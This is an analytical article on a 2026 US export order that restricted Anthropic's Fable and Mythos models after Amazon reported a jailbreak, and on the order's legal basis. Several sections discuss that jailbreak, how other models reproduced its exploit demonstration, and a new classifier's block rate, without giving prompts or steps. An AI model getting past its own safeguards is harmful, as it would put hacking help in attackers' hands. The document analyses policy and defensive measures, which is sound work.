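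Security expert Katie Moussouris went further than Anthropic and argued that nobody had bypassed any safeguard, according to The Register. In her view, Fable was doing legitimate defensive work that it should do.

BIS head Jeffrey Kessler gave Congress a more cautious version than Sacks's. His prepared testimony in *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026) lists the agency's big enforcement cases, including its case against Applied Materials, but does not mention Anthropic. When members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked him on July 14 about the order, he would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". In S&P Global's (2026) account, he did not repeat the claim that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem.

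Kessler said that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rather than BIS, was responsible for assessing models. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order, and that is-informed letters did not need such a review. If the evaluation he described began with Amazon's warning, officials had about a day to complete it. They may have relied partly on what they had learned from tests before the release, but the results had apparently not led them to stop the release.

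*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also relays a Semafor report that the government suspected a group linked to China of having already used the jailbreak. That would help explain why Lutnick's letter was about foreign military intelligence. But Semafor couldn't tell what evidence the government had, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised the suspicion with the company. Without more evidence, it is hard to give the claim much weight.

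### Testing the report and the repair

Anthropic tested how much the Amazon method added to what attackers could already do. Amazon's report described flaws that Fable had found, and several weaker models found the same ones. Anthropic also tried the report's one exploit demonstration on eight other models, and all eight reproduced it. They were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, and Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8; OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5; and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

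If the results are right, the order did not stop foreign spies from doing what was demonstrated, because they could have used Kimi, which no American order could switch off. The inclusion of Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, also suggests that the task was not very hard.

Anthropic ran the test on its own behalf during the dispute, and its post does not give the prompts or the number of attempts each model needed. The test also compared the models only on work that Fable had already done, so it did not establish whether someone could adapt the Amazon method to get something out of Fable that the other eight models couldn't produce. Anthropic said the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, while officials said it exposed all such abilities. The public evidence supports Anthropic on the examples in the report, but it doesn't show what else the method could have made Fable do.

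The two sides were partly arguing about different things. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same risk because none exceeded the level Mythos had reached. That claim was about the underlying model, whereas Anthropic's test was about what had got past the safeguards. If both were right, the question is whether a small hole in the safeguards makes a large one more likely, and officials who had expected the safeguards to hold might reasonably have thought so. Anthropic answered that every developer's safeguards have small holes, and that it had other defenses, such as monitoring and keeping customer data for 30 days to investigate misuse.

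Anthropic nevertheless worked with the government to train a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, Fable may provide some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

A 99 percent success rate can still leave room for a patient attacker. If each attempt had exactly a 1 percent chance of getting through, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed is

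1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

or 63 percent. The true figure should be lower because the classifier blocks more than 99 percent, and someone who tried 100 times might well attract attention. The percentage also applies only to the technique that Amazon reported. Someone with a different technique might do better or worse.

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it doesn't say how much more often. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable's users get a notice and an answer from the weaker Opus 4.8. Some of the affected users will be programmers trying to make their software safer.

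CAISI did the only government examination that anyone has described in much detail. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the center that Kessler named as the government's assessor thought well even of the old safeguards, which had alarmed the administration. That fits poorly with talk of a cyber weapon, though strong safeguards can still have a serious weakness. The account is also Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion, and the company had good reason to quote the most favorable part.

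In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon and other partners. Ratings run from 0 to 4 and depend on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools rates 0 regardless of the other factors. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, in December 2021, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it then would have been severe. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

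Amazon's finding would presumably also rate 0 on this scale, because every model Anthropic tried could do the same. The administration might object that such a scale measures what a jailbreak has produced so far, whereas its own main concern was what the next one might produce. Still, if officials and companies had agreed on a scale before June, they could have debated a rating on Friday's calls. Instead they had only the word "jailbreak", which Anthropic uses for anything from a minor nuisance to a complete failure of the safeguards.

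### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic published its own, more detailed list of four commitments:

- Give designated government partners early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand during the tests.
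- Investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, tell the government about them, and share the new safeguards so that others can test them.
- Set up teams to work on the government's research priorities, and provide substantial computing power for its tests.
- Work with the government and other companies toward a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic had been doing some of this for nearly two years, and it had let the government test Fable before the release. The most concrete additions seem to be the dedicated teams and computing power. Anthropic also started a program for outside researchers to report jailbreaks and began setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

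These commitments have little to do with nationality, and Anthropic did not agree to check its users' passports. Lutnick lifted the restriction on foreigners after Anthropic improved a filter that applies to everyone and promised to cooperate more closely with the government. This suggests that officials were mainly worried about the safeguards and used a nationality rule because export law gave them a quick way to act.

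The settlement also left the government free to impose restrictions again, as Lutnick's second letter reserved the right to adjust the license requirements if circumstances changed. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary process in the President's executive order of June 2. This probably makes companies feel less free to decline that process.

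### Was the company singled out?

Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic objected to their use for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and was fighting the designation in court. When another department shut down Anthropic's best models a few months later, some people suspected revenge. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery".

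Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the suspicion some support when he celebrated the order and wrote of the Pentagon's earlier break with Anthropic that "every passing day proves why that was the right move". Sacks had also clashed with the company repeatedly, though he denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. If GPT-5.5 had the abilities that alarmed officials, it is fair to ask why they did not restrict it too.

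Some officials also talked about Anthropic's behavior as much as its model. One told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the order. Willison (2026) quotes an Axios report in which a source familiar with the administration's thinking said the solution might be an "attitude fix". These remarks are troubling even if they have nothing to do with the Pentagon, because a security control should depend on what a model can do and who can access it.

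But the warning came from Amazon, which had money at stake in Anthropic's success and no obvious reason to help the Pentagon punish it. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Jassy's contact in the administration was Bessent, whom a source described as "the more reasonable actor" compared with Hegseth. By both sides' accounts, officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily before issuing the order. They lifted it in less than three weeks, when they could have kept it in place if they had wanted to hurt the company.

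The treatment of OpenAI is also some evidence against a special grudge. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners approved by the government. Officials had asked it to limit the release. The next very capable model from another company therefore faced restrictions, as the administration official had told Axios it would. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the government made a request of OpenAI before the launch, whereas it gave Anthropic an order three days after a launch, and because by late June officials had a good reason to show that they were treating companies alike.

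The evidence fits a real security scare better than a plan to punish Anthropic. Bad relations between the company and the administration probably made the scare worse, because they left officials less willing to accept Amodei's assurances and quicker to read his arguments as a refusal. A worse motive would be easier to rule out if the government had published its evaluation of Fable or the results of the same tests on other models. In August, a letter from the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) still described the security concern cited in the June 12 order as "undisclosed".

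## Whether US law lets the government license access to a hosted model

Anthropic obeyed the June 12 order, which ended before any court had ruled on whether it was lawful. That question is still open, and it will matter the next time officials want to restrict a model. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as extending laws on the transfer of sensitive technology to the mere use of an AI system.

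The order was lawful only if the models were items under the EAR, a foreigner's use of them was an export, and at least one of the two provisions Lutnick cited allowed a worldwide license requirement. The EAR clearly covered the models in some form. The government has a much weaker case that answering a prompt exports them, and neither provision fits a ban on every foreigner well. Export law probably let BIS require a license for the weights and for some dangerous answers, but probably not for ordinary use of the hosted model.

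### Technology or software

A trained model includes program code and weights, so at least part of it must be software or technology, and the EAR cover both. BIS did not have to decide which category applied before requiring a license to ship a copy of Fable to London, because the military-intelligence rule that Lutnick cited applies to any item subject to the EAR.

The difference matters for foreigners inside the United States, because the deemed-export rule doesn't cover finished programs. It also matters for the other provision Lutnick cited, which covers emerging "technology" and may not extend to software.

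Lutnick's letter named the models themselves. Mayer Brown notes that this would be the first time the Commerce Department had treated an AI model, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. To count as technology, something must be information needed to make or use another item, and the letter did not identify any such item.

The government could answer that the weights are information necessary to use the model's own software. BIS seems to have taken roughly this view in January 2025, when it listed weights as technology. The argument is reasonable for weights, but less so for the running model, which is more like a machine than instructions for building or operating one.

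### What BIS had told cloud companies

Before 2026, BIS had considered remote use of computers and software in three advisory opinions, which are written replies to questions about how the EAR apply.

The January 2009 opinion concerned companies that rent out computing power over the internet. BIS wrote that such a company does not ship or transmit any item to the customer, so the EAR do not cover the service and the company does not have to ask about the customer's nationality. The company would be exporting technology, however, if it also sent the customer unpublished technical instructions subject to the EAR.

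This opinion gives Anthropic only limited help. The customers in the 2009 case ran programs on rented machines, and the provider could not see what they were running. Anthropic's customers use Anthropic's own model and pay for the knowledge it provides. BIS also warned that different facts might lead to different obligations.

The 2011 opinion was about a cloud company whose foreign staff might see controlled technology that customers had stored on its servers. BIS reasoned that the company was not the exporter of its customers' data and so could not be making a deemed export. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) objected that anyone who gives a foreign national access to controlled technology is a deemed exporter, whether or not they are an exporter in the ordinary sense. The objection is a good one, but even if BIS was right, the opinion would hardly help Anthropic, because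 Anthropic owns the weights that its foreign engineers see.

BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) is the opinion closest to the Fable case. It addresses online stores where customers use a program on the store's server without downloading it. BIS concluded that no software is exported when a foreign user sends data to an American server and gets the processed data back. It saw no basis for requiring a license, even though the question covered encryption software on the control list and users who worked for foreign governments.

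BIS left one possibility open in that opinion, writing that "there may be export of technology in this context". It did not elaborate, but presumably it meant that a program could send back controlled technical information, which a hosted AI model can do.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cloud Computing* (2013), BIS was then the only main US export agency that had given formal guidance on the cloud. Mayer Brown reports that companies came to rely widely on the three opinions. BIS wrote the opinions in reply to particular questions, and it may change its position. But it had not announced a change before June 2026, and all three opinions were still on its website at the end of that month.

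The regulations' conditions for approved data centers abroad, which CustomsMobile reproduced in August 2026, do not prohibit providing API access to AI models, and would do so only if the government put equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States. BIS wrote these conditions for foreign data centers, but the wording assumes that computers in the United States were under no such restriction.

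### Distillation and the meaning of "release"

To require a license for a foreigner inside the United States, the government has to show a release of technology or source code, but a Fable user sees only the model's answers. Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the model, especially since BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as a release.

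The government's most promising reply is that access to a hosted model allows distillation. If a Chinese laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by asking it enough questions, access to the answers may eventually be nearly as useful as access to the weights. Anthropic has complained of such copying, so it would have trouble denying the danger.

Harvard Law Review responds by comparing distillation to reconstructing source code from object code. A skilled engineer can recover something like the source code, though the process is slow and difficult, yet BIS excludes object code from deemed exports. If object code is not a release of the source code that could be reconstructed from it, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make an answer a release of the model.

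This comparison works only for people inside the United States. Sending object code abroad is still an export, so Anthropic would have to rely mainly on the 2014 opinion for a customer in Toronto.

The distillation argument has two further problems. First, a laboratory that distills Claude trains different weights on Claude's answers and never receives Claude's own weights, so it may end up with a similar ability without anyone having revealed the original technology. Second, distillation takes a great many answers, while a Canadian lawyer who wants one contract summarized learns almost nothing about how the model works. The danger of distillation might justify a license for bulk use or for customers building rival models, but it is a poor reason to treat every prompt as an export.

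### The military-intelligence rule

Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license for "specific exports, reexports, or transfers" because of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user or use. The section names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and covers countries under US embargo. It covers military-intelligence users located elsewhere only if BIS has identified them.

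The government can argue that diversion is a worldwide risk and that a license requirement limited to China would be easy to evade, because a spy agency can rent a server in Canada or hire someone in Paris to type its questions. Mayer Brown also accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS's finding of risk some factual basis.

But the rule requires "specific" exports, and every use by every foreigner is hard to describe as specific. Just Security reports that the Commerce Department had usually issued is-informed letters about particular counterparties. If a general fear of diversion were enough to cover everyone, BIS would hardly need the list of countries or the limits on who counts as a user elsewhere. The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, whom the company knew by name and could have screened for ties to foreign intelligence.

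A court might still largely defer to officials' assessment of the risk, since judges rarely claim more expertise on foreign espionage than the government. But section 744.22(b) adds a license requirement only to exports, reexports and transfers. If answering a prompt is none of these, the section does not apply, however serious the risk is.

### What the emerging-technology provision requires first

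Lutnick's other authority was section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of ECRA. It tells the Commerce Department to control emerging and foundational technologies. According to the text on LegalFix, it also expressly lets the department impose interim controls by notifying someone of a license requirement. The best argument for the order is that Congress evidently expected BIS to act by letter when there was no time for a public rule.

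The difficulty is that the provision covers technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". That subsection of the US Code requires the President to establish a regular process with Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies to identify technologies essential to national security. According to FindLaw, those agencies must consider how far the technology has developed abroad, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would limit its spread. The process must also include a period for public comment.

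Neither Harvard Law Review nor Mayer Brown mentions any such identification of Fable, Mythos or frontier models generally. Kessler told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the order. Those departments might have identified the technology earlier, in which case the government could produce the record. Otherwise, the government would have to argue that it may impose an interim control before the technology is identified. That reading would suit an emergency, but it would give the words "identified pursuant to subsection (a)" no effect.

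In June, people argued about the same factors that the statute lists. Anthropic said that other models, including a Chinese one, could reproduce what had alarmed the officials. The statutory process would have required the officials to consider how much a control on two American models could achieve if Anthropic was right.

### When the answer itself is the export

Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, in which export controls would apply to some of a model's answers. The control list already covers technology for developing intrusion software. If Fable wrote a detailed, unpublished guide to building exploits and sent it to a company in Shanghai, Anthropic might have exported controlled technology, just as a human researcher would by emailing the same guide.

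This avoids most of the trouble with "release", because the user plainly receives the answer. It also fits the opening that BIS left in 2014. Mayer Brown thinks Lutnick's letter might even be read in a similar way, to mean that BIS was concerned with offensive outputs and was not claiming authority over AI models generally.

But the theory covers far less than the order did. The table below compares the theory with a control on the weights alone and a control on all use, assuming BIS requires a license for whatever counts as the export in each case. The lawyer in Toronto wants a contract summarized, the private company in Shanghai wants the guide to building exploits, and the Canadian engineer handles the weights for Anthropic in California.

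| What counts as the export | Lawyer in Toronto | Company in Shanghai | Engineer at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | No license | No license | License needed |
| Controlled answers | No license | License needed | No license for the weights |
| Any use of the model | License needed | License needed | License needed |

Only the broadest theory would let the government block the lawyer in Toronto from using the model, and it has the least support in the regulations. A control on the weights has the firmest legal basis but would not affect ordinary users. Rozenshtein notes that such a control might keep some of Anthropic's researchers from accessing the model when the company needed them to fix it.

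In Rozenshtein's view, the government would need to justify the ban as preventive to go from restricting controlled answers to banning all foreign use. If Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop controlled answers, it might be reasonable to cut off everyone who could receive one. That justification depends on how well the safeguards worked, which is disputed. Harvard Law Review adds that an answer nobody has requested does not exist yet, so a ban based on what Fable might write looks like another control on potential access.

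Existing license exceptions would narrow the theory further. A private German security company could receive much of this material without a license, and so could anyone who needed it to fix a flaw. An is-informed letter might override those exceptions, but Lutnick would have had to specify which controlled items he meant.

### Other powers the government could have used

BIS could have added a temporary 0Y521 entry to the control list. Mayer Brown suggests doing this once officials know which technical features worry them, so that every developer can see the threshold. A public entry would have answered the complaint that Anthropic was singled out, but it would not have settled whether hosted use is an export, because the list only determines which items need a license to be exported.

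BIS would also have had to decide what to control. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two standards. A government could restrict a model only if it adds substantially to what adversaries can already do, or it could restrict any model that has a sensitive ability. Applying the narrower standard requires current knowledge of models worldwide. The broader one is easier to administer but could cover nearly every frontier model. Hoefer worries that officials will choose between them by accident, through a series of individual orders. A letter to one company makes this more likely, because it need not state a general standard.

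ECRA also provides for controls on what Americans do in connection with missiles, nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and foreign military intelligence services. This power fits a hosted service best, though Lutnick did not rely on it. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) amended the EAR to carry out these controls. They can apply to a service even when nobody exports anything, as BIS had already said in the 2009 opinion. There it warned cloud companies that they would need a license if they knew their service would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere.

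In 2025 BIS issued similar guidance on AI chips. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), BIS warned that giving access to advanced chips for training AI models could require a license, because the models might be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China and other arms-embargoed countries.

An order on this basis could have barred Anthropic from knowingly assisting Chinese military intelligence, which was close to the danger Lutnick described. It would not have applied to a Canadian with no such ties. It would also have done little about a spy Anthropic failed to recognize, which may be why officials wanted something broader.

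The remaining candidate is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis for most US sanctions. Sanctions can cover services, and Harvard Law Review notes that the sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based ones. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* pointed out that a cloud company could breach Treasury's rules by serving a user in Iran, even though BIS did not consider this an export of software.

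However, the Berman Amendment, an exception in IEEPA, bars the President from using the law to control "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. The government could reply that the Treasury's version of the exception protects only material that already exists, whereas a chatbot writes each answer on request. It is unclear which side would win, but the government's argument seems stronger for a custom-written exploit than for an explanation of French grammar.

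Sanctions would have been poorly suited to this purpose in other ways too. The existing emergency order on information technology, Executive Order 13873, was designed for imports and requires officials to determine which countries or persons are foreign adversaries, a label that cannot sensibly apply to every foreigner. The Treasury office that runs sanctions has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. Harvard Law Review concludes that IEEPA would have been a weaker basis than the EAR.

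### The Remote Access Security Act

Five months before the order, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would add "remote access" to the activities BIS can regulate under ECRA, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location than the item's, if the Commerce Secretary determines that such use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

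The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, and sent it to the Senate, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* still listed the bill in the Senate Banking Committee in August. WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act* shows that Senator David McCormick introduced a Senate version in December 2025, which went to the same committee. Unless the Senate passes one of the two bills before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the legislation.

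Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as evidence that BIS did not already have this power. The House debate supports this reading. Representative Lawler, the sponsor, described a "major loophole" and said export controls on physical items do not apply to remote access under current law (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). Representative Amo, speaking for the Democrats, said the laws "do not explicitly cover" remote access.

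Amo's wording leaves the government some room to argue that it already has the power, since a power can exist without being explicit. Legislators also sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about existing law, and a vote by one chamber in 2026 cannot change what a 2018 statute means. Still, the bill's supporters from both parties told the House that the agency needed a new power, which makes it harder for the agency to say five months later that it already had it.

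The sponsors talked mostly about Chinese companies renting advanced chips. One of them, Representative Baumgartner, told the House that the bill covered persons of concern from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but the text the House passed applies to any "foreign person". It would cover a Canadian in California who uses a model on a server in Virginia, if the model is a controlled item and the Secretary makes the finding of risk. The bill would therefore give BIS much of the authority it claimed in June, including authority over people from friendly countries.

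It would add few safeguards. The Commerce Department would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations on remote access, the risk they address and their likely economic effect. But the duty applies to regulations, so BIS might avoid it by sending a letter to one company instead of issuing a regulation.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

In November BIS found a way to control some remote use of chips without calling that use an export. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to send advanced AI chips to an overseas data center if the exporter knows that the center will rent out a lot of computing power to companies from China or another country under a US arms embargo. Shipping a chip abroad is an export, so BIS can require a license for the shipment and use that license to control who may use the chip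 remotely.

BIS had tried something similar on a smaller scale in January 2026. A rule in the Federal Register required applicants for some chip licenses to list remote users who were in China, Russia or six other places, or whose parent company was headquartered there, and to make sure the data center screened out unauthorized users.

The November rule applies above 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of how much computing a set of chips can do. An NVIDIA H100 rates about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly

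12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

Morrison Foerster explains that data centers linked to work as one are counted together. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

Suppose a data center in Norway orders new H100s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a company in Shenzhen. The exporter needs a license if it knows of the plan. It also needs one if the customer is a German subsidiary of the Shenzhen company, because the rule applies based on where the ultimate parent is headquartered. It does not need one under this rule if the customer is an independent French company, even if all the engineers using the chips are Chinese citizens. If the data center rents to the French company first and later switches to the Shenzhen company, the data center itself must get a license before switching.

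| Date | Effect |
|---|---|
| November 19, 2026 | The rule took effect on publication |
| January 19, 2027 | Public comments close |
| February 17, 2027 | End of the 90 days in which data centers already serving covered companies must get a license to continue |

A center that misses the February deadline could face "future export restrictions". BIS also commented on the legal status of earlier rentals to Chinese companies, and Morrison Foerster considers those comments contestable.

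The rule does not directly cover ordinary use of a hosted model, and it seems to depend on the chip being, or having been, exported. A chip that an American company buys and installs in Virginia never leaves the country, so BIS could not easily use this method to stop foreigners from using a model that runs there. BIS presumably had this gap in mind when it wrote the rule for overseas data centers, and only Congress clearly has the power to close it.

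The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), reads the rule as considerably narrowing BIS's old position on cloud services without entirely overturning it. If BIS had been confident that remote use was already an export, it could have said so and left out some of the rule's provisions. BIS's press release says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, and they may also have chosen this approach because they preferred the safest legal ground. The June letter remains the exception either way.

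The rule also removed 4E091, the control-list entry for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS can still restrict weights by letter or create a new entry.

### The Legion lawsuit and the limits on court review

On June 23, 2026, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose, sued the government. The company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and had built it on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside and planned to ask it to block the order while the case went on. Legion called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

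Legion argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority under the statute, that using a model over the internet was not a release, and that the models were informational materials. Legion was a good plaintiff because it had Canadian developers, so the order would have hurt the company even if Anthropic had found a way to keep serving Americans. Anthropic did not join the suit.

Legion dropped the case after access came back, so the court never ruled. One of its lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that every company building on American AI still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". Courts sometimes decide a dispute that has ended, if it was too short to litigate and is likely to happen again to the same plaintiff. Legion might have argued this, since Lutnick had kept the right to restore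 controls, but few small companies would want to pay for a lawsuit about a problem that had gone away.

The members of Congress who sent Lutnick twelve questions on June 18 had no more visible success. In an August letter, a senator still called the security concern undisclosed, so if Lutnick did reply, his reply did not make the facts public.

ECRA itself would also make a future lawsuit harder. People usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires most agencies to consult the public before making a rule and lets courts strike down arbitrary or unlawful decisions. According to FindLaw, ECRA exempts the functions officials carry out under it from both provisions. A company therefore can't use the Administrative Procedure Act to argue that an is-informed letter was unreasonable, that BIS ignored the evidence, or that BIS abandoned its cloud opinions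 without explanation.

The exemption does not remove the comment period that ECRA's own section on emerging technologies requires, but that requirement is weaker if nobody can easily get a court to enforce it.

Constitutional claims should survive, including a claim that the order restricts speech. A user would have to base the speech claim on prompts and answers. Plaintiffs can also ask a court to stop an official who has acted entirely outside the powers Congress granted. Judges do so only when the violation is clear, and a debatable reading of "release" might not be clear enough. Legion's best response would have been that BIS's published opinions and the House's January vote showed how far the order went beyond the usual reading of the statute.

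A developer could also disobey such an order and, when the government sought penalties, argue in its defense that no export had occurred. If that argument failed, its executives could face up to 20 years in prison.

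## Release to customers approved by the government

The main alternative to a nationality rule is to release a model first to named organizations. The Commerce Department took this approach on June 26, 2026, when it let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for listed American organizations and their foreign employees. The two approaches give access to different people, as these hypothetical users show.

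| User | Rule against foreign persons | List of approved organizations |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian engineer at a listed US bank | Barred | Admitted if the listing covers foreign staff |
| American who maintains a free program on her own | Admitted | Barred unless someone lists her |
| German electricity company | Barred | Admitted if listed |
| American at a listed company who secretly works for a foreign spy agency | Admitted | Admitted |

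A list of approved customers is easier to enforce than a nationality rule, because the provider only has to identify the organization, which already knows its own staff. In June, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on users' citizenship, according to the law firm HSF Kramer, but under the June 26 letter it did not need that data to restore access to Mythos 5. But a list leaves out nearly everyone, including most people who maintain software. Someone also has to decide who goes on it. Anthropic made that decision in April 2026, but by July the government was making at least part of it.

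### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing and the model its members would use, Claude Mythos Preview. Some accounts, including HSF Kramer's, call this model Mythos 5, but that is the name of the later model that the June 12 order restricted.

Anthropic did not plan to offer the preview to the public, because it did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block the most dangerous answers. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the video program FFmpeg, was 16 years old, and automated tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting it.

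Anthropic named 11 launch partners, all American: the technology companies Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Apple, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. Members could scan their own systems and open-source software, and agreed to share what they learned with each other where they could. They used the model through Anthropic or a cloud provider, so the weights stayed under Anthropic's control. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

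The first large group of foreign members came on June 2, when Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organizations based in more than 15 countries, subject to its security requirements. They included power, water, healthcare and communications providers, and suppliers whose software governments use. Anthropic estimated that for most members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It didn't name the organizations or countries, so outsiders can't tell which allies it favored. Neither announcement mentions a foreign government agency as a member.

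Foreign members then had to wait for Mythos 5, since Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government when the export order ended.

The June additions brought Glasswing to about 200 members. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. If 200,000 needed them, the program reached about one in a thousand of them.

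In October, Anthropic replaced the single list with three tiers of access that security teams can apply for. Existing Glasswing members move to a tier called Specialized Access, and the available models include Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's notice does not mention government approval of applicants, so the company may have regained some control over who gets access, though it could also be consulting officials privately.

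### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing. Large technology companies had already agreed in May to share models with the government before release, and officials were not blocking any releases, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*.

The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told several agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. It would work in four steps:

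1. The government develops classified tests of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on meets that threshold.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
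4. The developer and the government work together to select those partners, who get the model early.

HSF Kramer describes the 30 days as a review before public release, but the text places them before the release to trusted partners. It also sets no limit on how long those partners may have exclusive access to the model. A developer could therefore release the model to its partners after the full 30 days and still not know when it could sell to everyone else.

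The order does not define trusted partners or require them to be American. Their early access is meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. Giving access to a foreign power company could serve the second purpose if Americans depended on it. Another part of the order directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". Few organizations that small would appear on a list of the most important software companies.

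The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) reads this as reinforcing the administration's commitment to a voluntary approach. But the disclaimer covers only that section, and a later clause preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. Lutnick therefore did not contradict the order when he used export law against Anthropic ten days later. Another clause prevents companies from using the order to claim rights against the government in court.

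The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies weaknesses in a voluntary scheme. Major developers may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. If the government collects sensitive details about many models, its systems also become a more attractive target for spies.

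### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

The government used a similar process before it finished the framework. On June 24, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government had asked the company to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners, according to The Information. The two White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy made the request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes it as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

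The preview began on June 26 with about 20 partners. Accounts differ on who chose them. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says only that OpenAI had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean that it sent officials a list only to inform them. But Altman told employees in a memo, reported by Quartz (2026), that the government was approving access one customer at a time. The memo is more specific and seems the better evidence, though Altman may have wanted disappointed employees to know that the delay was not his idea. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI proposed the names and officials could veto them.

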